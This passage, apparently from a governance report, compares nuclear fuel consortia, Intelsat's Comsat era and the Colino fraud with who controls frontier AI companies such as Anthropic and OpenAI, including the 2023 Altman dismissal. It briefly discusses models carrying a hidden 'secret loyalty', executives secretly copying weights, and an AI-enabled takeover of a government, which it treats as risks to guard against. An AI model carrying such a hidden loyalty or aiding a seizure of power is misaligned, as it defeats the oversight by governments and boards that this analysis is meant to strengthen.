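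In a paper sent to the IAEA in June 2007, Russia set a high standard for such schemes. It said that a country that kept its non-proliferation commitments should be sure of receiving a scheme's services whatever happened in international politics.

Ukraine became the obvious test of that promise. It relied on Russia for reactor fuel, wanted other suppliers and had considered enriching uranium itself. Its leaders disagreed about nuclear cooperation with Russia, but by October 2010 the country had bought a 10% stake. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

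It is unclear whether Ukraine sold its shares, wrote them off or left them on the company's register after either event. In 2020 the International Panel on Fissile Materials described Russia and Kazakhstan as active participants in the centre and did not mention Ukraine, but it was writing about another company, so the omission is weak evidence about Ukraine's shares.

The shares, whoever holds them now, could not have helped Ukraine much in a war with Russia. If Russia refused to supply enriched uranium, Ukraine could not force it to with 10% of the votes. If Ukraine refused to buy from an enemy, it would lose the main benefit of membership. And if Loukianova is right that members must forgo enrichment at home, Ukraine had promised not to build the plants that would have made it independent of Russian enrichment.

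In 2020 the panel was writing about the other Russian-Kazakh venture, the Uranium Enrichment Center, in which Kazatomprom had owned 50%. The venture considered adding capacity at Angarsk in 2009, shelved the plan in 2010 and relied on a plant in the Urals instead. When Kazatomprom sold its stake to its Russian partner, TVEL, it kept one share to continue cooperating with Russia's nuclear industry. If one share is enough for that, it secures participation more than control, and the 10% stakes in the international centre may have served much the same purpose.

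### Britain's request to Urenco

Britain, the host state, wants help from its partners in Urenco, which changes the value of their votes. On 6 November 2024 the British government announced that it was exploring ways to make reactor fuel for defence purposes again. In its written statement, *Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (UK Parliament, 2024), it promised to respect the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Britain's voluntary 1995 moratorium on making nuclear material for weapons. In June 2026 the government formally asked Urenco to help.

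Britain stopped making highly enriched uranium for military use in 1962 and has since relied on the United States. The International Panel on Fissile Materials thinks the request reflects doubts about future American supplies. The United States ended its own production in 1992 and now fuels its naval reactors from old stocks, although it has ordered a pilot plant to restart production.

On paper, Britain could enrich uranium for submarine fuel at Urenco's plant at Capenhurst in north-west England, because the Treaty of Almelo's ban on weapons-grade uranium covers bombs but not submarine fuel. The plant would have to stay on the list of sites open to IAEA inspection, but Britain could withdraw the military uranium from the agency's controls. The panel thinks Britain's partners in Urenco are unlikely to agree, since they created the company for commercial work.

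The panel considers the other route, a separate military plant outside Urenco, more practical. The treaties restrict centrifuge work outside the joint companies only when it is commercial, and a plant that supplied the navy would not be. The treaties also forbid helping states without nuclear weapons to get them, but Britain already has them. Because the plant would not belong to Urenco, the treaty inspection rules for the joint companies would not apply to it.

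For a military plant, Britain would still need centrifuges from the Enrichment Technology Company, which Urenco and Orano each half own. Neither treaty committee has explicit power to deny a member government centrifuges. However, the Treaty of Cardiff's guarantee of supply would not cover a military plant, so the company would be free to refuse. The panel argues that the Dutch, German or French government could block the supply by telling its representatives how to vote.

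The division of votes supports that argument best for France. Orano, which the French state controls, has half the votes at the Enrichment Technology Company, enough to block an ordinary resolution. The Dutch state owns a third of Urenco, so Britain and the German utilities could together outvote it on Urenco's instructions to the Enrichment Technology Company, unless Urenco's rules require wider agreement. The German government, which had no shares, would have had to persuade E.ON and RWE, which had already defied it over the reform of Urenco.

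None of the three seems likely to try. The panel thinks France is extremely unlikely to object, because its own enrichment plant uses the same centrifuges and supplies low-enriched uranium for French naval reactors.

The Dutch government responded on the day Urenco announced the request. In *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, the foreign minister, Berendsen (2026), told parliament that when Urenco was founded, Britain had reserved the right to use the company's technology for national defence. According to the letter, Urenco must cooperate, and its involvement is compatible with international law. The cabinet believed Britain's plan contributed to the security of the Netherlands and its allies. The government could not publish further details, according to an accompanying memo, and gave no sign that it would seek parliament's approval.

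If Urenco must cooperate, the Dutch state is not free to use its votes to block that cooperation. But Berendsen did not say where the obligation comes from, and the panel could not tell whether anyone had recorded Britain's reservation in 1970. The treaty text does not prevent Britain from building a military plant, but that is weaker than requiring Urenco to help.

A vote at the Enrichment Technology Company would also formally be an internal company matter, even though governments would probably make the real decision. The panel doubts that the public could scrutinise it much. Shareholding can therefore give a government a veto and let it avoid explaining to its own parliament how it used that veto.

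The German government had said nothing in public when the panel wrote. The panel suggested that the government might still be making up its mind or might prefer to avoid a debate, and that it was under less pressure to comment because the utilities held the shares. It had also said little in March 2026, when members of the Bundestag asked what it knew about plans to enrich uranium to just under 20% at Urenco's British site. It referred them to web pages of the British government and Urenco, although it may well have known more, since it sits on the Joint Committee.

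The request began to attract attention in Germany in August. On 13 August, Wyputta's *Deutscher Urananreicherer* (2026) reported Urenco's confirmation that Britain wanted its support at Capenhurst, and raised the question of a German veto. Urenco's *Half Year 2026 Unaudited Financial Results* (2026), published the same day, described repairs to the centrifuges at Capenhurst and the design of a plant for advanced civil fuel, and stated that the group's principal risks were consistent with those at the end of 2025, but did not mention the defence request. A reader of the results would have taken Capenhurst for a purely civil site, although Urenco was hardly concealing the request, which it had itself announced six weeks earlier.

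In November, reports emerged that Germany planned to buy the utilities' third of Urenco. Government sources told the newspaper Handelsblatt that Germany wanted to secure European control of a strategically important fuel producer with a central role in Britain's nuclear deterrent (Stenlund, *Tysklands energiplan*, 2026). The purchase would not reflect a general preference for state ownership, since the same government still intended to return two energy companies, Uniper and Sefe, to private investors after nationalising them in the energy crisis, as the anti-nuclear website umweltFAIRaendern pointed out in *Militärische Interessen* (2026).

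Opponents took the plan as support for Britain's project. Mona Neubaur, the Green Party economy minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, whose ministry supervises the Gronau plant, said she was stunned and accused Berlin of backing a shift from energy to military use. An anti-nuclear campaigner objected to Germany joining a nuclear arms race through Urenco (both reactions in Wyputta 2026, *Atomare Rüstung*). They may be right, but a government that wanted to limit Britain's use of the technology would also have a reason to buy. The shares would give Germany its own votes in Urenco, and therefore a direct say over Urenco's half of the centrifuge maker. As of mid-November, neither the purchase nor Germany's answer to Britain was official.

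The prices of these stakes give some idea of what they include. *Duitsland wil belang in uraniumverrijker Urenco kopen* (2026), an agency report published by Nieuws.nl, gives a figure of €4 billion for a third of Urenco, which values the whole company at about €12 billion. The price Ukraine paid for a tenth of the Angarsk centre, which unlike Urenco does not own its plants, valued the whole centre at less than $1 million.

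Urenco's partners have leverage that Iran never had, because they control the supply of centrifuges. Iran paid for the Eurodif plant in advance, and France could run it without further help. Britain would have to keep its partners' goodwill at least until it had the machines, and probably for as long as it needed spare parts. Partners who controlled an AI cluster's replacement chips would have the same kind of leverage.

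### Managers in the three disputes

None of these disputes involved managers acting against all the owners. When Eurodif went to court against Iran, the French state, which had the largest interest in the company, was on its side. At Urenco, one shareholder made the request and another approved it. At Angarsk, the Russian state owns most of the centre and controls the plant that does its enrichment, so managers would have had little room to defy the state.

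The cases are therefore evidence only about governments and their partners, and even that evidence is limited. Iran's experience is enough to refute the claim that a shareholding guarantees access to the product, but three consortia are too few to show how often a host state would cut off a partner. Weak voting rights should not be blamed for all of Iran's trouble, because a revolution and a cancelled contract came first. Nobody has tried to block the centrifuges at Urenco, so the power to do so is only inferred from the company's structure.

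Inspectors were watching the uranium, so few managers would have tried to divert it under any form of ownership. State shareholders therefore shouldn't get credit for the absence of rogue managers either.

In these consortia, keeping secrets from the owners conflicted with letting them check on the operator. Barring Eurodif's foreign partners and Angarsk's members from the technology made sense when the main fear was that a partner would copy it. But Arms Control Today pointed out that without this information, Eurodif's partners might struggle to judge even whether to invest in new equipment. They would have found it harder still to tell whether the managers were misusing the equipment they had.

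An AI cluster would have a worse version of the same problem. If a partner government cannot examine a model's weights because the others fear it would copy them, it cannot test the model for a secret loyalty either. The owners would need to agree on inspectors to examine the weights for all of them, and the director would need to be excluded from choosing the inspectors.

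## Case histories of private companies inside treaty organisations

The disputes over Eurodif, Angarsk and submarine fuel were between governments. Two other episodes tested whether a treaty organisation can control private companies. From 2012 the owners of Urenco tried to sell it to private buyers while keeping its technology under government control. In the 1960s and 1970s a private American company, Comsat, managed Intelsat, the international organisation that owned the first global system of communications satellites. Intelsat's director general also defrauded it, a rare case of managers acting against all the owners at once.

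### Who wanted to sell Urenco

At the start of 2013 only the Dutch state wanted to keep its third of Urenco. The British government was selling public assets to reduce the national debt, and in April it announced that it would prepare a sale. The UK government's *Government to proceed with Urenco sale to realise value for the taxpayer* required any sale to protect Britain's security and non-proliferation interests and to give taxpayers value for money. E.ON and RWE had wanted to sell for over a decade, according to Hibbs and Rengifo, and Germany's decision in 2011 to give up nuclear power made them more determined.

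In May the Dutch government changed its mind and decided to join the sale, largely because it feared remaining a shareholder after the others sold. The finance minister, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, explained the decision in a letter to the lower house of parliament, which appears in the Tweede Kamer's *Deelnemingenbeleid Rijksoverheid* (2013). If the others sold, the Netherlands would become a minority shareholder among new and probably private owners, and buying more shares would cost too much. Selling together would also bring a higher price, because buyers pay extra for control of a company.

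The Dutch state came to own the Dutch third of Urenco partly by accident. When the Dutch set up their enrichment company in 1969, the state took 55%, which it meant to reduce over time, and Shell, Philips and others held the rest. But private investors stayed away because they doubted that politicians would keep accepting nuclear power. The state raised its stake to 98.5% in 1980 and bought out the last private holders after 2009, according to ministers' answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Opwerking van radioactief materiaal* (2020). The German third has always been private. Urenco's founders evidently did not think that non-proliferation required full state ownership.

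Urenco had several possible buyers. A Reuters report carried by VOA, the American public broadcaster, in early 2013 valued the company at up to €10 billion and named the reactor builder Westinghouse and the French company Areva among those interested. Members of a German state parliament cited press reports that four private equity firms were also interested, and that a Hong Kong billionaire and Russia's state company Tenex had been ruled out for political reasons (Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen).

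Patrick Upson, a former head of the Enrichment Technology Company, which designs Urenco's centrifuges, led a group that was ready to bid for 66% of Urenco but would not name its partners. Nothing suggests that Upson had improper aims, but the bid shows how someone who once ran the most secret part of a consortium could return as its controlling owner, with backers the governments could not identify.

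### The veto on a sale and its limits

Each of the three governments could stop a sale through its veto on the Joint Committee. The German government told members of parliament in February 2013 that it had a right to a say in ownership questions (Bundestag 2013). The parties also agreed that year that no shareholder would sell until they had found another way to protect the public interest, as the Dutch economics minister later confirmed in the Tweede Kamer's *Deelnemingenbeleid rijksoverheid* (2017).

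With only a veto on sales, the committee would have had no obvious way to take shares back from an owner it had approved, however that owner behaved. The governments therefore wanted powers that would last beyond the sale.

Dijsselbloem called the power that the British and Dutch states already had over Urenco "positive control". As majority shareholders, they appointed most of the board, could block any proposal at a shareholders' meeting, and could keep unwelcome investors from taking control. They could also make Urenco carry out the Joint Committee's decisions, which the treaty itself does not enforce.

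State control of Urenco looks a little weaker in the board figures that ministers gave parliament in 2020. The board then had nine seats: a chief executive, a finance chief, an independent chair and six non-executive directors. The British state, the Dutch state and the German utilities each named two of the six. The British and Dutch governments had therefore chosen four of the nine directors, one short of a majority.

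The board decides by majority vote, and it appoints and dismisses the chief executive, the finance chief and the chair. If those three and the utilities' two directors voted together, they could outvote the governments' four directors five to four. The governments would then have to rely on their two thirds of the shareholder votes, which they normally use once a year.

Information reached the owners slowly too. Dutch finance ministry officials discussed the agenda with the state's holding company before each board meeting, but ministers told parliament that shareholders do not usually see the contracts a company signs. The Joint Committee generally met twice a year, never together with the shareholders, and the finance ministry took no part in its work. Ministers argued that this separation ruled out conflicts between the two bodies. The separation would also have made it harder for either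 body to notice a pattern of misconduct that showed up partly in the accounts and partly in the security reports.

### The safeguards that the governments designed

Dijsselbloem listed ten powers that the three governments would need after a sale. These included approving and dismissing directors, approving shareholders and the size of their stakes, taking away a shareholder's votes, and obtaining the information needed to supervise the company. The governments could also have forbidden certain activities, or ordered Urenco to do research for security reasons.

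The Dutch draft law of 2014 turned many of these powers into legal rules. According to the text in the Staatscourant, it would have barred anyone under United Nations or European Union sanctions from holding shares, along with residents and companies of countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Investors from countries that had not ratified an additional protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider inspection rights, would have had to stay below 3% of the shares and votes. An investor who broke the 3% limit would have lost all rights attached to the excess shares, including votes, except the right to dividends.

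The draft's rules on directors matter more for insiders. A director whom the British or German authorities had suspended or removed from one of Urenco's sister holding companies would automatically have lost the same position at the Dutch one. Any one of the three governments could have done this alone, so the Joint Committee's unanimity rule would no longer have protected managers.

It would also have let a host government that wanted to seize the company suspend the directors most likely to resist, although the other governments would have had to accept each replacement. A suspended director may still have his passwords and the loyalty of the staff.

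The three countries planned to use different legal instruments. Under the Dutch law, a new Dutch company would have held all the tradable shares. Britain and Germany would each have received a golden share with rights to protect the public interest, as the Dutch economics minister, Henk Kamp, explained to parliament in February 2016 (Tweede Kamer, *Deelnemingenbeleid rijksoverheid*, 2016).

After the Dutch published their conditions in 2013, officials speaking for the British and German shareholders, and some of the interested buyers, warned them that no new owner would find such terms acceptable, according to Hibbs and Rengifo. The governments were proposing to keep much of the control that an investor would be paying for. One banker described an alternative to Reuters, which was to sell only 49% and leave the British and Dutch states with a bare majority. That would have preserved their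 votes without any new law, but the sellers would not have received the extra money that a buyer pays for control.

### Why no sale followed

The talks soon fell behind. In November 2013 the Dutch government expressed doubts about the plan, and Mei Li Vos, an MP from the governing coalition, said she saw no reason for a sale (City A.M.'s *Urenco stake sell-off plan stalls again*). In January 2014 Dijsselbloem told parliament that the negotiations were complex and that he could not give a timetable (*Deelnemingenbeleid Rijksoverheid*, 2014). The Dutch parliament was uneasy but not firmly opposed. It had rejected one motion to declare the shares strategic and another to explore buying a 51% stake.

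By 2015 Britain, the Netherlands and the two utilities, E.ON and RWE, had agreed on the outline of a new structure for Urenco. Germany's government then delayed an agreement on centrifuge technology because it wanted a structure that could accommodate the conclusions of a commission it had appointed. The commission was working out how to pay for dismantling the country's nuclear plants, a question that affected E.ON's and RWE's liabilities.

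The package that the three governments agreed in 2016 then failed because E.ON and RWE wanted a stock-market listing and Germany ruled it out. Kamp said in 2017 that Germany objected because anyone can buy shares in a listed company, and it was unsure whether German law gave it enough power to vet, suspend and remove shareholders. Britain and the Netherlands would have accepted a listing on certain conditions.

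Some Dutch members of parliament were surprised that E.ON and RWE, which together owned one third of Urenco, could stop the plan. Kamp replied that the shareholders' agreement required their consent to the necessary change in the company's articles. The obstacle was therefore a private contract that the British and Dutch states had accepted as shareholders.

The German government gave a different account in December 2016, in the Bundestag's *Pläne von RWE und E.ON zum Verkauf ihrer Anteile am Urananreicherungsunternehmen URENCO* (2016). It stated that the three governments had failed to agree on a legal structure for a listing and had dropped the option in mid-2016. In its view, the question of the utilities' consent did not arise. Both accounts may be accurate about the listing. On consent, the Dutch version fits events better, since the bill failed as soon as the utilities refused. Germany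 reported no further talks after the refusal and planned none.

Despite its veto, Germany was not well informed about the sale either. The German government could confirm that the sellers had tested the market, but it had no direct knowledge of the details (Bundestag's *Verkauf von Uranfabriken der URENCO* (2015)).

Britain and the utilities still wanted to sell in 2017. By 2020 Dutch ministers considered the existing safeguards sufficient and had no sale on the agenda, while Britain was exploring its own law. In June 2026 Berendsen described the same three equal shareholdings as in 2013. By November Germany reportedly wanted to buy.

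No outsider acquired a share in Urenco for 13 years, which is fairly good evidence that a treaty body can keep out owners it distrusts. The evidence would be stronger if a shareholder had tried to sell in defiance of the committee, but none did, and disagreements about price and the form of the sale were partly responsible for the lack of a sale. The episode provides much less evidence about managers, because almost everything the governments negotiated concerned who could own the company, apart from rules on directors that never became law.

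### Comsat and the American vote in Intelsat

The Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat) was more like a frontier AI company than Urenco's private shareholders were, because it ran the technology as well as owning part of it. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) covers Comsat's history and proposes early Intelsat as a model for an international AI project.

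In 1961, American government departments disagreed about who should own a satellite system. The Defense Department preferred a private owner because it feared that legislation for a public one would take too long. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with foreign governments itself, and the Justice Department worried about monopoly. The telephone company AT&T seemed likely to build and dominate its own system if the government did nothing.

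The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 was a compromise that created a private company with a public mandate to build a global satellite system with other countries. Telephone and telegraph companies, known as carriers, received half the shares, and the general public received the other half. The board had 15 members: six for the carriers, six for the public shareholders, and three named by the President.

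A majority on that board was eight, so the carriers could not win a vote with their own six directors, which limited AT&T's influence. When the carriers and the public shareholders disagreed, the President's three directors could decide the outcome, since their votes would give either side nine. If the two groups agreed, the three could only object. The President's directors were not necessarily officials. In 1987 President Reagan chose to reappoint Michael McManus, a former White House assistant who was by then a vice president at the drug company Pfizer (Reagan Library (1987)). A director with a full-time job elsewhere would have had limited time to find out what Comsat's engineers were doing.

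The 1962 Act also gave the government powers over Comsat outside the boardroom. The President could supervise Comsat's relations with foreign governments and international bodies. Comsat had to notify the State Department when it began business negotiations abroad, and the department advised it on foreign policy. If Comsat acted against the purposes of the Act, the Attorney General could ask a court to intervene.

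Intelsat began in 1964 under interim agreements among the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. A committee of members governed it, and Comsat, a private American company, managed it. Comsat also represented the United States on the committee, where it held the largest vote. It took instructions from the US government when foreign policy was at stake.

Members' votes depended on their expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules limited dilution by new members so that its share could never fall below 50.5%.

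Ordinary decisions needed only a majority, which Comsat held alone. For 14 important kinds of decision, Comsat needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes, or 72.6% in total at the start. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so at least one European member had to agree. On some of these matters, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the committee had not agreed after 60 days. The Europeans could therefore delay a contract for 60 days, but they could not stop it if Canada, Australia and Japan all sided with Comsat.

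In practice the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. Comsat had reason to seek agreement, because the system needed ground stations in other countries, and members had the right to own and operate theirs. Unlike the foreign partners in Eurodif, members also had free access to inventions and technical data, so their engineers could judge for themselves whether Comsat was doing its job well.

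But the extra 12.5% only let the other members block decisions. Because the American share stayed above half, they could never pass one that Comsat opposed. They could reject a satellite contract, but could not order Comsat to open its files or replace an executive.

Comsat eventually lost the management of Intelsat because of a clause in the original 1964 agreement. The United States had obtained favourable terms quickly by promising to negotiate permanent ones later, which it expected to be less favourable. Talks opened in February 1969, and the permanent agreements took effect four years later. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and transferred management from Comsat to Intelsat's own staff over a transition period that ended in 1979.

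The other members thus removed Comsat, a private manager they could not outvote, although it took 15 years from the first agreement. Comsat's arrangement was temporary from the start, so they could reopen it without asking for a favour. At Urenco, the arrangement had no end date, so E.ON and RWE could keep it in place by refusing their consent to change.

### Richard Colino and the fraud at Intelsat

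Intelsat still faced danger from insiders after its own staff replaced a private manager. Richard Colino, who became its director general, had worked for the American communications regulator before the 1962 Act and later for Comsat (Seavey 1985, *Interview with Richard Colino*). Time's *The Mysterious Fall of a Star* reports that he earned about $250,000 a year, had a chauffeur and a housing allowance, and was admired by his peers.

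Intelsat dismissed Colino in 1986. He and two associates later pleaded guilty in connection with a scheme to defraud the organisation of about $5 million through building contracts, Tech Monitor reported. Intelsat sued him for $50 million, and he sought protection from his creditors. His deputy, José Alegrett, repaid more than $1 million. Alegrett also pleaded guilty in September 1988 to conspiring to defraud Intelsat of $4.8 million (Los Angeles Times, *Former Executive in Satellite Group Admits Fraud Plan*).

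Intelsat had 115 member countries at the time of Alegrett's plea, and its two most senior executives had worked together against all of them. Organisations often rely on a deputy to notice what the chief is doing, and that check fails when the deputy is part of the scheme. More owners would have helped only if one of them had someone examining the building contracts.

Background checks would probably not have excluded Colino either. He had served in government, knew the industry, and was well paid. Urenco screens for people who might give secrets away, and Colino's offence involved no secrets.

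The case is a limited guide to power grabs. A fraud on building contracts leaves invoices and payments, and outside contractors know about it. The victim can recover some of the money, and a court can imprison the culprit. Someone who used an AI model to take over a government might control the courts by the time anyone understood what had happened. Colino's punishment also depended on the host state, since American courts handled the case and the American government had no reason to protect him.

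Colino's fraud shows that a manager who answers to many governments can still act for himself, though one case can't show how often consortium managers betray their owners. Unlike A. Q. Khan, Colino headed the organisation and stole for private gain.

### The same tools applied to an AI company

Governments used or designed several tools for dealing with private parties in these two organisations. The table shows what would happen if they applied each one to a frontier AI company that joined a treaty project.

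| Tool | At Urenco or Intelsat | With a frontier AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | The 1962 Act created Comsat and fixed its board | The company already exists, and its owners may resist new terms |
| Directors chosen by governments | Three of 15 at Comsat, four of nine at Urenco | They depend largely on what managers tell the board |
| Veto on new shareholders | Any of the three Urenco governments | Does not affect founders and staff who are already inside |
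| Suspension of a director by one government | In the Dutch draft law, never enacted | Works only if the director also loses access to the weights and chips |
| Temporary terms for the manager | Comsat lost its role by 1979 | A departing manager could keep a copy of the weights |

The founding statute was the strongest of these tools, and it will be the hardest to repeat. Congress set Comsat's governance rules before the company had any shareholders to object. Frontier AI companies already have investors, founders and charters, so a government that wants seats on their boards must legislate over the owners' objections or buy their agreement.

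Governments could make access to a jointly owned cluster, or to public contracts, conditional on a company accepting powers like those in the Dutch draft. The warnings from Urenco's prospective buyers suggest that some investors would withdraw, and a company that already had enough chips of its own could refuse the offer.

Satellites are a weak comparison in other respects. Forethought concedes that AI has higher stakes and more important military uses, and that governments were more involved in satellite technology than they have been in AI. The armed forces set up their own satellite systems, so Comsat never controlled the most dangerous uses of the technology. A Comsat engineer who misused a satellite could have interrupted or listened to telephone calls, which is serious but would not have given anyone control of a country.

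Comsat also bought its satellites from outside contractors, while AI companies develop their most capable models themselves. When Comsat handed over management of the satellite system, the satellites were in known orbits, and it could not secretly have kept a duplicate. An AI company could keep a copy of its weights even if inspectors watched it transfer them to a new operator.

Frontier AI has no obvious equivalent of the members' ground stations either. A satellite was of little use to Comsat unless other countries received its signals, which gave those countries day-to-day leverage. The managers of a finished AI model can run it for themselves alone, on chips in one building, without any foreign partner's cooperation.

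## Company charters and filings that show who controls frontier AI

The managers of a frontier AI company answer, at least on paper, to a board of directors. In the United States, shareholders normally elect the directors, the directors hire and dismiss the chief executive, and shareholders and directors must both approve changes to the charter, the company's founding document. Founders hold most of the votes at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX. Anthropic divides that power between its founders and a trust, while OpenAI gives it to a charitable foundation. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within a week.

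### Votes at five companies

The table shows the position in late November 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, appears under SpaceX, which took it over in February 2026.

| Company | Who elects the board | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can change the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors, and the founders' share decides the rest | The board, where the trust's four directors can outvote the others | The board and shareholders, but the founders can block most changes |
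| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation elects all directors | The board, which the foundation can replace | The board and shareholders, but the foundation can replace directors who propose a change it opposes |
| Alphabet | Shareholders, among whom Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half the votes | The board, which Page and Brin can replace | The board and shareholders, but Page and Brin can block any change |
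| Meta | Shareholders, among whom Mark Zuckerberg has more than half the votes | In practice, nobody against Zuckerberg's votes | The board and shareholders, but Zuckerberg can block any change |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Shareholders, among whom Musk has most of the votes | In practice, nobody against Musk's votes | In practice, nobody against Musk's votes |

Google's founders, Page and Brin, could check Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, if they learned of misconduct and disapproved of it. Meta and SpaceX have no such check, because the person with most of the votes is also the chief executive. Zuckerberg owns less than 15% of Meta's shares, but some of them carry ten votes each. If Meta's directors dismissed him, he could vote them out and have their successors reappoint him. A government that bought ordinary shares in either company would share in the profits but have very little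 control over the company.

### Anthropic's founders and trustees

Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance investors' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

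*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the company's five classes of stock. The public buys Class A shares, which have one vote each. Business partners such as Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have the same financial rights but almost no votes. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters. Classes F and T have one share each and carry no right to profits.

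The seven founders hold the Class F share through Founder LLC. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives this share 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Issuing more stock cannot dilute that percentage, so the public can never have more than 49.9% of these votes.

The founders' financial stake is much smaller than their voting power. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for its public mission, which implies a total of about 17 billion shares. The founders therefore own about a tenth of the company together. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, after which the founders could still outvote everyone else while owning about 2% of the company.

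A majority of Founder LLC's seven members decides how it votes the Class F share, so any four founders can control the share together (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they can't form a majority, the share's votes follow the split among Class A votes. The share lapses once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, but until then, fewer founders are needed for a majority as others leave. If only three remained, two of them could cast 50.1% of the company's votes. Those two could be Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president.

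The Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust and lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. The share resembles the golden shares that Britain and Germany would have received at Urenco, but a private body holds it. In late October the trust had four trustees, including the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and one empty seat. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, but the founders helped choose the first ones. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the arrangement a gamble on the trustees' character.

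The trust's majority on the board has already lapsed once in practice. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted in a forum comment that the trust's appointees became a majority on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. One of those appointees resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the seat was still empty on 7 October, so the trust had chosen only three of the six serving directors.

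The charter in force at the time let the chief executive break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. He presumably could not have used that power to save his own job, but a tied motion to dismiss him would have failed anyway. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat, but they left it empty for at least four months.

Accounts of the trust's power differ. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), the German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the later filing gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. Both accounts can be true if the trust blocks decisions only through the directors it appoints.

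Anthropic's trust can therefore choose most of the company's board members, but it cannot give orders. The Joint Committee at Urenco is in roughly the reverse position.

One provision comes close to addressing stolen weights. The charter in force in early October required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, loops found. The trust could then ask its directors to stop the transfer. This would help if the company planned to give a model to a customer or a government. It would not help if an executive secretly copied the weights, because the trust would get no notice, or used the model inside the company, because there would be no transfer.

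How the trust could lose its power is the least clear part of the structure, and the published accounts cover different dates:

- In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust.
- In early October, the charter allowed the trust's share to become ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several share classes agreed. loops inferred that any way of dissolving the trust against its will must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.
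- The filing of 26 October lets the founders and employees together overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

If Mowshowitz is right, the trust is better protected from outside investors than from the company's own people, whom it would have to restrain in an internal power grab. An executive plotting one would still need the support of enough founders and staff, who might refuse if they knew about the plan.

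Under the filing, once the founders' share has lapsed, directors will serve three-year terms in three groups, so shareholders will be able to replace only about a third of them each year, according to Reuters reporting cited in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This would slow down both a hostile buyer and shareholders who wanted to remove a bad board. If someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission obtained the trust's share, the directors would still have to follow the public purpose.

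Delaware law lets shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation sue to enforce that duty if they hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, 2% would have cost $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold lets many investors sue. But courts usually defer to directors on business decisions, and someone could copy a file long before a lawsuit ended.

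### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In 2023 a non-profit controlled OpenAI's business. Its board had six members: Altman, the president Greg Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Brockman as chairman and dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

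The board was entitled to do this because four of its six votes were enough, and investors had no right to appoint or remove the non-profit's directors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board. In terms of voting rights alone, few technology companies have had a board more independent of its investors.

Brockman resigned the same day. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft offered jobs to him, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. By 20 November, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed. Besides loyalty, many employees had a financial motive, because they expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

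On 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return as chief executive. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board, and the fourth, Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer website Quora, stayed.

The directors gave way, though no court had overruled them and no shareholder had outvoted them, because they might otherwise have kept control of a company with almost no staff. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to much of its technology, so Altman and the staff could have resumed similar work there fairly quickly. Microsoft had no vote, but its offer of jobs and chips gave it more influence in those four days than a board seat would have.

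An independent review later found that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concern about the safety of the company's products. There was no attempted coup, and nobody accused Altman of planning one. Many employees thought the directors had made a serious mistake, and perhaps they had, but the board also explained its decision very poorly. Directors with clear evidence that a chief executive was plotting against a government might well keep the staff's support.

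Even so, the 2023 episode at OpenAI is fairly strong evidence that the legal power to dismiss a chief executive is not enough to make a dismissal last. A board also needs employees who will keep working for it and a supplier that won't help the person it dismissed. The employees' threat to leave worked because OpenAI could not run without them. As AI takes over more of the work at frontier AI companies, employees will have less leverage over a board, and a rogue chief executive will need fewer of them.

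Anthropic's Class E shares give employees a formal vote in some matters. Mowshowitz believes that employees can overrule the trust by siding with the founders. If so, an alliance like the one that defeated OpenAI's directors through resignations could defeat Anthropic's trustees under the company's own rules.

### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

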